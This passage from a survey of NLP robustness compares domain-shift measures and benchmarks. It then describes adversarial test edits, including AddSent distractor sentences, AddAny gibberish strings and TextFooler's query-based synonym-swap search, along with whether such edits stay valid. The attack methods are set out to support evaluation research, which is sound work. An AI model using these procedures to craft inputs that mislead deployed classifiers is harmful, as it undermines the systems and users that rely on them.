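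The set-up may explain part of the SearchQA result. Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for in-context models, which would remove the answer from some long passages. That would lower these models' scores, so it can't explain their greater robustness on the other datasets.

### What changes along with the text

When a model does badly on one of these datasets, it is difficult to say what it failed at, because the source, the style of question and the annotators all change together. BioASQ's medical passages contain technical vocabulary, but different people also wrote its questions, with different instructions and a different idea of a complete answer than SQuAD's annotators had. Natural Questions uses Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, but its questions come from people searching Google.

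Differences in annotation conventions can also lower a model's score. Suppose SQuAD's annotators would mark "three minutes" as the answer to the kettle question, and another dataset's annotators would mark "in three minutes". On the second dataset, a model that follows SQuAD's convention has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅔, for an F1 of 80 out of 100. It loses 20 points on every question of this kind, although it has understood the passage. This may also explain some of the difference between fine-tuned and zero-shot models, since a model fine-tuned on thousands of SQuAD examples learns SQuAD's conventions, which help on SQuAD and can hurt elsewhere.

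Datasets also differ in difficulty, as the human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA showed. To tell whether a model does poorly on NewsQA because it transfers badly or because the questions are harder, one needs to know how well it could do if trained on NewsQA.

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, made this comparison systematically. A domain, in their sense, is a body of text with its own topic, style or medium. They use three scores for a move from a source domain S to a target domain T:

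- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source.
- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target.
- ST is the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target.

The source drop is SS − ST, which is what researchers usually report. The target drop is TT − ST, the loss compared with a model trained on the target domain. Adding and subtracting TT shows how they are related:

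SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST).

The first bracket on the right is the in-domain difference, which measures how much harder the target is for a model that learned from it. Hence

source drop = in-domain difference + target drop.

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B. The source drop from A to B is 90 − 75 = 15 points, but the target drop is only 80 − 75 = 5, and the other 10 points reflect B being harder than A. A model trained on C scores 70 on C. The source drop from A to C is again 15, but the target drop is 70 − 75 = −5, so the model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C.

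Calderon and colleagues describe how a negative target drop can occur without an error. A model trained only on graduate-level maths problems may learn little because the problems are too hard. A model trained on school problems could then do better on the graduate set by solving the few easy problems in it.

If every domain serves as source and as target equally often, the in-domain differences cancel out and the average source drop equals the average target drop. Calderon and colleagues give made-up scores for all six moves among domains A, B and C, and both averages are 2.5 points. But for only the three moves to a harder domain, the average source drop is 15 points and the average target drop is about 1.7. They argue that research on challenge sets makes the mistake of looking only at such moves, because it reports source drops on test sets that are harder by design.

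To see how large the two drops are in practice, they tested 21 models on seven tasks with five or six domains each, over 14,000 shifts in total. Fine-tuned models were trained on one domain and tested on another. For in-context models, only the examples in the prompt came from another domain. The table gives the drops in points, averaged over models. The scores are F1 for the first four tasks and BERTScore for the last three. BERTScore measures how close in meaning a generated text is to a reference text.

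| Task | Where the domains come from | Average drop, fine-tuned | Average drop, in-context | Worst source drop, fine-tuned | Worst target drop, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspect sentiment | Several review datasets | 23.0 | 3.4 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Sentiment | Five Amazon product types and a set of airline reviews | 3.5 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Natural language inference | Five genres of one dataset, MNLI | 2.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
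| Question answering | Six topics within SQuAD | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Question generation | The same six topics | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Summarisation | Five topics on Reddit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Title generation | Six Amazon product types | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

Aspect sentiment means finding the things a review comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and judging the opinion of each. It is the only task with a large average drop. On three of its domains, the best fine-tuned model averaged 74.4 in domain and 47.2 out of domain, a drop of 27 points. GPT-4, with four examples in the prompt, dropped 3 points, from 51.0 to 47.9. The two models' out-of-domain scores were almost equal, much like those of the best fine-tuned and in-context models of Awadalla and colleagues.

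In nearly all the tasks, a model's score on a new domain was closer to what models trained on that domain achieved than to its own score at home. Calderon and colleagues therefore regard the target drop as the better of the two measures when only one is available. A short calculation supports them. If sources and targets are drawn independently from the same pool of domains, SS and TT have the same variance, and

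Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)].

When a model's score on a new domain is more closely related to that domain's difficulty than to the model's score on its source domain, source drops vary more across shifts than target drops do, so a few source drops are a less reliable guide to the average. Measuring the target drop, however, requires labelled training data from the target domain, which developers facing a new kind of text usually lack.

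### Do challenge sets overstate the problem?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a change of domain generally hurts performance less than results on challenge sets suggest. But their benchmark contains no challenge sets, so they did not measure a target drop on one. They base the conclusion on ordinary domains, where the largest source drops mostly came from moving to a harder domain.

A challenge set, unlike a hard domain, can be easy for a model trained on similar examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on ordinary inference data scores 90 on its own test set and 55 on HANS, while a model trained on HANS-style pairs scores 99 on HANS. The source drop is 35 points, the target drop is 44, and the in-domain difference is −9. The difficulty of HANS would then explain none of the drop. The first model could have learned to handle HANS, but its training data would not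 have been enough for it to do so.

The drops are also mild largely because of how Calderon and colleagues built the benchmark. They wanted to change as little as possible apart from topic, so they gave all the domains in a task the same amount of training data and balanced the classes. In five of the seven tasks, the domains are parts of a single dataset with one set of annotation guidelines. Fine-tuned models lost 0.6 points on average moving between topics within SQuAD, while Miller and colleagues' models lost 14.0 points moving from Wikipedia to Reddit. The 14.0-point drop is a source drop, which can include a difference in difficulty, but people lost only 2.9 points on the same questions, so difficulty probably accounts for little of it.

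The two tasks that combine datasets, aspect sentiment and sentiment, have the largest average drops for fine-tuned models. Domain difficulty also explains the least in these tasks. The in-domain difference accounts for 27% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops in aspect sentiment and 34% in sentiment, compared with 75% to 96% in the other five tasks. The claim that large source drops mostly reflect harder domains is therefore weakest in the tasks closest to a dataset shift. Combining datasets may not be the whole reason, because the words for aspects of a laptop and of a restaurant meal have little in common, regardless of who labels them.

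One of their follow-up experiments also suggests this. The version of SQuAD they used includes questions that the passage does not answer, and in the main benchmark these made up 20% of the questions on every topic. When they restored the original shares, which ranged from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6.

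Calderon and colleagues argue that if models lose points under such controlled conditions, they will lose more when several things change at once. This is a good reason to think that domain shift is a common problem. It also suggests that the average drops they report are low estimates for shifts between datasets, which weakens the conclusion that the problem is generally mild.

### Choosing the hardest shifts on purpose

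Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, have the opposite complaint, that the usual tests shift too little. For example, researchers often train a sentiment model on one of the datasets IMDb and SST and test it on the other, but both consist of film reviews. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to turn the texts of each dataset into vectors and compared the averages. On a scale where identical datasets score 100, IMDb and SST scored 84.6, among the highest of any pair. They also found that a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 on new Amazon reviews and 92.7 on IMDb. (IMDb has no neutral reviews, which probably makes it easier, so this is also a case of a misleading source drop.)

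The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, each with one home dataset for training and three others for testing. The home datasets were chosen to be large and varied, and the test datasets to come from different sources and have little similarity to the home dataset. Among the candidates from each source, priority went to the one that caused the largest drop in score for a model trained on the home dataset. The drops are very large. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 47.4 on DynaSent and 49.9 on a set of tweets. A model trained on MNLI fell from 89.4 to 36.2 on ANLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33.

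A benchmark built this way can show whether a new training method helps on hard shifts. It can't show how bad a typical shift is, because the size of the drop decided which datasets got in. ImageNet-A has the same limitation at the level of single photographs. Many of the 15 test datasets are also not dataset shifts in the narrow sense:

- People wrote at least some of the sentences in DynaSent, ANLI and AdversarialQA in order to fool a model.
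- AdvCivil consists of existing comments that an automatic attack has altered.
- GPT-3 wrote the text of ToxiGen and much of WANLI.

They compared five methods for improving robustness with ordinary fine-tuning, and only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. This adversarial training method had made no difference in Awadalla and colleagues' tests. Most of its gains were small. On question answering, it added 1.3 points on NewsQA and 2.1 on SearchQA and lost 0.1 on AdversarialQA. Its largest gain, from 57.5 to 63.6, was on AdvCivil, the one dataset made by altering existing texts. On the other two test sets for toxic comment detection, it lost 1.6 and 0.9 points.

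BOSS also complicates the picture of a single trend. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the models, the length of training, the amount of data and the share of parameters that training could change, and plotted the score on each test dataset against the score at home. In sentiment analysis and in labelling names, the points lay roughly on a straight line. In question answering, the score away from home rose slowly at first and then quickly, as it did on DROP for Awadalla and colleagues. In natural language inference it often fell before it rose. Their explanation is that models first learn shortcuts, such as judging by word overlap, and only later learn the task itself. On AdvCivil, better models at home did steadily worse. (The section "Why the two tests rank models differently" takes up the theory of these trends.)

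The two studies had similar results for in-context learning. In BOSS, fine-tuned models did better on the datasets they were tuned on, and large language models usually did better on the others. For example, a fine-tuned model scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 37.5 on SearchQA, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with examples in its prompt, scored 82.3 and 69.6.

### What is in-distribution for a model that has read the web?

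All these comparisons require deciding which distribution counts as in-distribution. For a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD the choice seems clear, although BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. It is much less clear for a large language model, whose training data may include millions of Reddit threads, product reviews and news articles, and perhaps the test items too. Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for such a model. In their view, one can be sure only of a shift in time, so the test data must be newer than the model's training data.

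Effective robustness depends on the choice of reference dataset, and a model can look more robust simply because it was not fine-tuned on the reference. Suppose two models both score 60 on questions about Reddit posts. Model S, fine-tuned on SQuAD, scores 85 on SQuAD and 65 on NewsQA. Model N, fine-tuned on NewsQA, scores 70 on SQuAD and 80 on NewsQA. If SQuAD is the reference, N looks more robust because it matches S on Reddit despite a lower SQuAD score. If NewsQA is the reference, S looks more robust because it matches N on Reddit despite a lower NewsQA score.

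This happens with real models, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared image models trained on ImageNet, which has a fixed list of labels, with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models looked more robust when the reference test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was made from YFCC.

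Their solution is to use both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two home test sets, they predict its accuracy under the shift as

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and they choose w₁, w₂ and b to fit a large group of models. The line of Taori and colleagues becomes a plane, and the rest of the definition stays the same. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another set of captioned pictures, the average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference and zero with both references. The plane also fitted much better. On ImageNet-R, a test set in the same comparison, a single reference explained 22% of the variation in accuracy and the two together explained 98%.

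One method, WiSE-FT, kept a sizeable advantage. It averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and it still had an effective robustness of 4.7 points when applied to CLIP models trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues do not treat this as proof, because they are unsure how to define the training distribution of a model with averaged weights.

Most of Taori and colleagues' image models that were furthest above the trend had learned from far more data than the standard training set, though extra data did not always help. Shi and colleagues' result raises the possibility that some of that advantage also came from the choice of reference. It applies even more directly to Awadalla and colleagues' zero-shot models, whose only reference was SQuAD. Some, and perhaps all, of their robustness could disappear with a second reference closer to their training data. However, Shi and colleagues'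 method requires knowing that data, and most developers of large models do not publish it.

A raw score on a shifted test doesn't depend on which dataset counts as home. When text-davinci-003 beats a fine-tuned model by 32 points on SearchQA, a developer with similar questions should prefer it. But the reason for the lead is unclear, and could be better generalisation, a much larger model, or earlier exposure to *Jeopardy!* questions.

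Two recent papers get around the problem of unknown training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-written stories that should contain almost no typos. Misspelled words are therefore out-of-distribution by construction, and the number of misspellings sets the size of the shift. This gives a clear answer for a toy model, but the shift is synthetic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) instead estimates how unfamiliar a text is by counting how often its word sequences occur in the pre-training data. Of the models tested, this was possible only for the OLMo family, whose training data is public. For the others, the paper uses perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, and reports that the two measures correlate well. Both measure how familiar the wording is, but not whether the model has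 practised the task.

### Testbeds from 2025 and 2026

Later tests on newer models show the same main contrast between fine-tuned and prompted models. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026), the task is to sort exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering a fact or applying it. A BERT model fine-tuned on one dataset had a weighted F1 of 0.58 to 0.69 on four others. GPT-5 scored about 0.75 on most of the datasets with no examples in the prompt, and higher with three or ten. Its scores varied less across datasets than those of the fine-tuned models, but it did not beat them on the datasets they were trained on. Prompting is therefore the safer choice if the exam questions come from many schools, and fine-tuning is better if they all resemble the training set.

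*Detecting the Machine* (2026) casts doubt on another finding of Awadalla and colleagues, that architecture does not matter. The researchers fine-tuned several encoder-only models to tell human from machine answers in the HC3 dataset. They then tested these detectors on text from five language models that had not supplied the training examples, both within HC3 and on another dataset, ELI5. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. Within HC3, the new sources of machine text hardly affected RoBERTa, which scored between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five language models. On ELI5, DeBERTa was close to guessing, with scores between 0.499 and 0.607, while ELECTRA still scored between 0.910 and 0.968.

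Whether a model is robust may also depend on which dataset it is tested on. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of either SNLI or MNLI, both natural language inference datasets. They saved each model at many points during training and scored every saved version on its fine-tuning dataset and on seven others. Scores on the seven tend to rise together, because a better model does better on most tests. They therefore predicted each of these scores from the score on the fine-tuning dataset and kept the remainder, which is essentially the saved version's effective robustness. Then they checked whether versions with a high remainder on one dataset also had a high remainder on another.

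The correlations between datasets followed no consistent pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different home dataset made the correlations more stable. One large OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

If this holds more widely, an average over 15 datasets, like that of Awadalla and colleagues, may be a poor guide to performance on a sixteenth. The evidence is limited, though, because the correlations are across checkpoints of the same model, not across different models. Each model also saw at most 128 training examples, and some did badly even on in-distribution data (the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 reached only 61% on MNLI). The seven test sets include HANS and other challenge sets, and Boglioni and colleagues did not check whether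 the ordinary datasets agree better with each other than with the challenge sets.

The largest of the newer testbeds defines the home distribution as the data used for instruction tuning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to follow requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took prompts from WildChat, a collection of one million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They divided the prompts by date, user type and location, which gave 192 pairs of home and test data. They trained three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each home set, 81 models in all. For every pair, they trained an "oracle" model on data similar to the test data but without the test prompts. GPT-4o judged whether the home-trained model or the oracle gave the better answer to each of 100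 test prompts.

The comparison with the oracle is a form of target drop, since both models answer the same prompts and difficulty cancels out. The model trained on the home data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the test prompts came from a different type of user. Two equally good models that tie 15% of the time would each lose about 42% of their comparisons. One model, trained on the first months of data and tested on a later month, tied 15% and lost 53%, so it was only a little worse than its oracle, whereas a loss rate of 88% is a large gap. The loss rate measures how often the oracle's answer was better, not by how much, so it can't be compared with a drop in F1.

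Some of the gap may also come from how the testbed divides the prompts. The oracle's training data and the test data come from the same group of users or the same city, so the same person may have written prompts in both, and people often repeat similar requests. An oracle could score higher partly because it was trained on prompts from the same users. Splitting the data by person would show how much of the gap remains for users whose prompts were not in the oracle's training data.

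## Test items edited by rule, by attack or by hand

Unlike a question from a new dataset, an edited test item can be compared with its original. The meaning of a score on edited items depends partly on whether the edits should change the right answer. When an item can be edited in many ways, it also depends on whether the score is based on a typical edit or the one that most reduces the particular model's performance.

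### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang's main program, AddSent, builds the added sentence in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and it replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word vectors, which places words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
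2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Each of 26 types has one fixed fake answer, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the English, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

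AddSent scores a model on its worst answer across the surviving candidate sentences, while AddOneSent adds one of them at random and so measures an average case. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, 16 published models had an average F1 of 75.4 with no added sentence, 46.6 with AddOneSent and 36.4 with AddSent. A random sentence therefore lowers F1 by about 29 points and choosing the worst one for each model lowers it by another 10, so most of the drop requires no search.

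Jia and Liang gave the same items to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent and to 79.5 with AddSent. The extra loss under AddSent is mostly an effect of the scoring, which counts the worst attempt on each question. If a group of three errs on 3% of questions for unrelated reasons, it will err at least once in five attempts on about 14% of them (1 − 0.97⁵). When people answered wrongly, they took the answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

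A further variant, AddAny, does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time, each time keeping the word that most lowers the model's expected F1. The resulting gibberish lowered the same four models' average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7, but it transfers only partly to other models. Strings chosen against an ensemble of BiDAF models lowered that ensemble's F1 to 2.7 but left Match-LSTM, another architecture of the time, at 48.8. Strings chosen against Match-LSTM itself lowered its F1 to 7.6.

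### Synonyms found by search

A model fooled by AddSent has missed a difference that matters. Attacks that swap words for synonyms test for the opposite fault, where a model changes its answer although only the wording has changed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known example, TextFooler, which attacks classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. TextFooler can see the label and confidence the classifier gives each text it submits, but not the classifier's weights.

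TextFooler first deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors. It drops those with a different part of speech, and those that make the whole text too different from the original on an automatic measure of similarity. If any of the remaining words flips the label, the attack succeeds, and TextFooler uses the one that keeps the text most similar. If none does, it substitutes the word that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In one film review, changing "impossibly contrived situations" to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "totally estranged from reality" to "fully estranged from reality" flipped the label.

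The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. For the last column, TextFooler changed the same share of words but picked them at random.

| Task | Original text | After the attack | After changes to random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| News items by topic | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

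BERT's accuracy fell to 11.5% because TextFooler found a damaging set of swaps for nearly all the texts BERT had classified correctly, using an average of 166 queries per review. BERT wouldn't necessarily fail on nine in ten reviews reworded without such a search. Even the last column reflects a harder test than average rewording, because TextFooler still looked for a damaging synonym at each randomly chosen word. The damaging swaps are also partly specific to the model. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a WordLSTM, an older type of network.

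In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose reporting both a worst-case and an average score over at least 100 edited versions of each text. The worst-case score counts a text only if the model gets every version right, while the average score uses the share of versions it gets right. A model that gets 97 of 100 versions right has a worst-case score of 0 on that text and an average score of 0.97.

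In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an attack's effect comes from its search for damaging tokens. They compared HotFlip, which uses a model's gradients to find the replacement that raises its error most, with random tokens placed in the same positions. HotFlip's tokens did more damage than the random ones in all six small language models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5).

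### Typos

Typos can be generated by rule, without an adversarial search. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) applies three rules to benchmark questions. The first replaces letters as if the typist had hit the wrong key, the second doubles a letter, and the third leaves one out. Each rule changes 10%, 30% or 50% of the words, picked at random, which gives nine versions of each test. The score is ordinary accuracy, so this is an average-case test. It tests invariance because a reader who can decipher the question should give the same answer.

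On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the largest loss from wrong-key typos was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. Two small Gemma models did slightly better with typos than without on a harder version of MMLU, and results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed no clear pattern. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. At the highest typo setting, the questions contain far more errors than most people would leave in a message.

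Error rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same unit. Chan and colleagues set the rate per character for typos and per word for synonyms. At a rate of 5%, a six-letter word has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of containing a typo, but only a 5% chance of being replaced by a synonym. At that rate, typos changed GPT-2's output about four times as much as synonyms did, probably largely because they altered more words.

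### Invariance tests, directional tests and contrast sets

A model could pass every test of invariance by giving the same answer to everything. Testers therefore also need edits that should change the answer. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) described in *Beyond Accuracy*, combines both kinds in a method borrowed from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and writes three types of test for them:

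- A minimum functionality test is a batch of short, simple items with known answers, often generated from a template. For a sentiment classifier, the template could be "The food was not {bad}", with a list of adjectives to fill the slot.
- An invariance test applies a change that should have no effect, such as a different city name in a complaint to an airline. The model fails if its prediction changes.
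- A directional expectation test applies a change that should push the prediction a known way. If someone adds "You are lame." to the end of the complaint, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

The score is the share of items the model fails. Invariance and directional tests check only how two outputs relate, not whether either is right, so a developer can run them on unlabelled messages from real customers. Ribeiro and colleagues found failures on simple items in commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In their user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Because the tester decides what to test, a failure rate measures the chosen weakness and not how often the model would fail on the mix of texts that customers send.

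In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), experts made contrast sets by hand, editing test items from ten datasets in small ways that usually change the right answer. For example, an expert might change "great actors, who save the film" in a review to "great actors, who can't save the film". A classifier that only reacts to the word "great" would get only the first right. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals, even though the experts did not choose edits to defeat any model.

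Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. Consistency can be much lower than accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it would get every item right in only about 66% (0.9⁴) of four-item sets. If its errors were concentrated in the same sets, consistency could be as high as 90%.

Kodavali and Singh also made edits that change the correct answer. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of these", which then became the right answer. On almost every benchmark, this lowered accuracy more than any of their other edits. The edit is risky because some exam questions ask for the best available option, and another option may be good enough once that one is removed. Scores rose on MuSR, a reasoning test with few options per question, but Kodavali and Singh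 found that models tended to pick "None of these" there whatever the other options were, so some of the right answers came from a bias.

### Changed names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), turns school arithmetic problems into templates. Annotators replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables and wrote down the conditions these must meet, for instance that nobody gives away more apples than they have. A program fills in new values and computes the answer. Each model answers 50 versions of each problem, which gives it 50 scores on what is in effect the same test. The variation among these scores shows how much they depend on the particular numbers. All the models did worse when the numbers changed, and changing only the names had less effect.

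In another version, they inserted a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%. The remark serves the same purpose as the Champ Bowl sentence in Jia and Liang's test.

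Writing templates by hand limits the number of problems. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one of their problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. A language model writes the solution as a formula, a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2, and code checks that it gives the published answer, 72. The language model then identifies which quantities may change, proposes new values (a = 30 and d = 5) and lists the exact phrases to replace. Code replaces them, so that Natalia sells clips to 30 friends in April and "a fifth as many" in May, and computes the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.

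This editing can introduce errors when a problem mentions a quantity twice. If a problem says some chairs have "a capacity of two people each" and later says that the rest "each had two people", changing only the first phrase makes the computed answer wrong. Automatic checks for such errors discarded 61% of the GSM8K problems, but only about 5% of those in two easier sets, MAWPS and MultiArith. The table gives accuracy in percent.

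| Model | GSM8K, 2,000 original problems | GSM8K, 732 edited problems | MAWPS, edited | MultiArith, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35 | 74.18 | 98.25 | 98.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95 | 80.60 | 96.62 | 98.25 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25 | 87.84 | 98.81 | 100.00 |

Barker and colleagues report that Gemma4 lost 25.82 points on GSM8K, but they measure the loss from 100% because they edited only problems that GPT-OSS had solved. Gemma4 had not solved all of these, so the figure overstates its loss. Comparing the first two columns gives a loss of about 7 points, which is probably too small because the problems GPT-OSS solves are easier than average. On MAWPS, Gemma4 scored higher on the edited problems than on the originals, where it scored 94.47. GPT-OSS's loss of 12 points is also inflated, because a model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it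 again, even with the same numbers.

### When the edit breaks the item

The main objection to edited tests is that a faulty edit can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that an attack's edited text may have to meet: keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original character by character, and not look altered. Which ones apply depends on the use. A student disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but people who trade pirated PDFs don't mind if a file looks altered.

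TextFooler is supposed to preserve meaning and grammar and to arouse no suspicion, but Morris and colleagues found edits that failed on all three counts. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and set the threshold at 4, "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, a similar program, averaged 2.70. For half of TextFooler's edits, an automatic grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

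Jin and colleagues had reported much better human ratings. Their judges scored the edited texts 0.91 out of 1 for similarity on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI. Morris and colleagues attribute these scores to the word "similar", which they say invites a high rating for two sentences that differ by a word or two, even if the change reverses the meaning. Jin and colleagues also asked people to label the texts, and the labels for original and edited texts agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for SNLI. In their example of an edit that goes wrong on SNLI, one sentence says that a kid is running, so "a kid is running" follows from it but "a girl is running" does not.

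Other checks came out worse for the attacks:

- Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, combined human ratings of single word swaps with a probability calculation for whole texts. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed, from four programs, changed the meaning.
- In *AdvExpander* (2020), crowdworkers judged whether pairs of questions meant the same. Their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's versions, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".
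- Chen and colleagues had annotators check three attacks and found 25.5% of the edited texts valid for one based on context, 20.0% for one based on synonyms and 31.5% for one based on typos.
- Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How Do Humans Perceive Adversarial Text?*, surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks would not work in practice where humans read the text.

The percentages differ because the checks measured different things (a changed meaning doesn't always change the label), but they support the same conclusion. The search makes the problem worse. A program that looks for any edit that flips the predicted label will find edits that reverse the meaning, because a good classifier changes its answer for those.

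Faulty edits distort the results of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 edited items are faulty, and every model is marked wrong on those 100. A weak model that also fails 40% of the 900 sound items (360) has 460 errors, 22% of which come from faulty items. A strong model that fails 2% of the sound items (18) has 118 errors, 85% of which come from faulty items. A rate of faulty edits that was tolerable in 2019 can therefore make a test nearly useless for a much better model.

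Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until the edits satisfied human judges, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The attacks that still succeeded exposed real faults. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

Automatic filters can also discard good edits. Chen and colleagues point out that a sentence with two ordinary typos may fail a filter for fluent text, although real users write such sentences. They prefer to limit the amount of editing and give lighter edits more weight. They set V₁ = θ₁ and Vₜ = 0.5 Vₜ₋₁ + 0.5 θₜ, where θ₁, …, θₙ are a model's scores from the heaviest edits to the lightest. For scores of 40, 60 and 80, V₂ is 50 and the final score V₃ is 65, while the plain average is 60.

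The objection applies much less to AddSent, because people screened its sentences. Jia and Liang read 100 of the examples that BiDAF got wrong and found one where the added sentence contradicted the correct answer, and seven with small grammatical errors.

### What an edit can isolate

The defence of edited tests is that they identify the cause of a mistake, which Miller and colleagues could not do for the losses on Reddit. The pattern over many items can also show how an edit misled the model. BiDAF kept its correct answers under AddSent more often when the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph. Such a run occurred in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures, which fits the idea that it was matching words. (Edits that Wikipedia's own editors made, which the next section covers, offer a similar comparison without the artificial sentence.)

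This defence needs two qualifications. First, a single edit can change several things. A synonym may be both rarer and less exact than the original word, and a fall in the score doesn't show which difference mattered. Second, language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some items will go from right to wrong without any edit. An experimenter has to run the original items more than once to know how many.

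### Paraphrased benchmarks

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models, from a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters to GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.3 produced both, replacing words with synonyms for the lexical version and rearranging the sentence while keeping its words for the syntactic version, for instance from active to passive. Each model answered every item once in each version, without a search for paraphrases that would lower its score, so the scores measure the average effect of one paraphrase.

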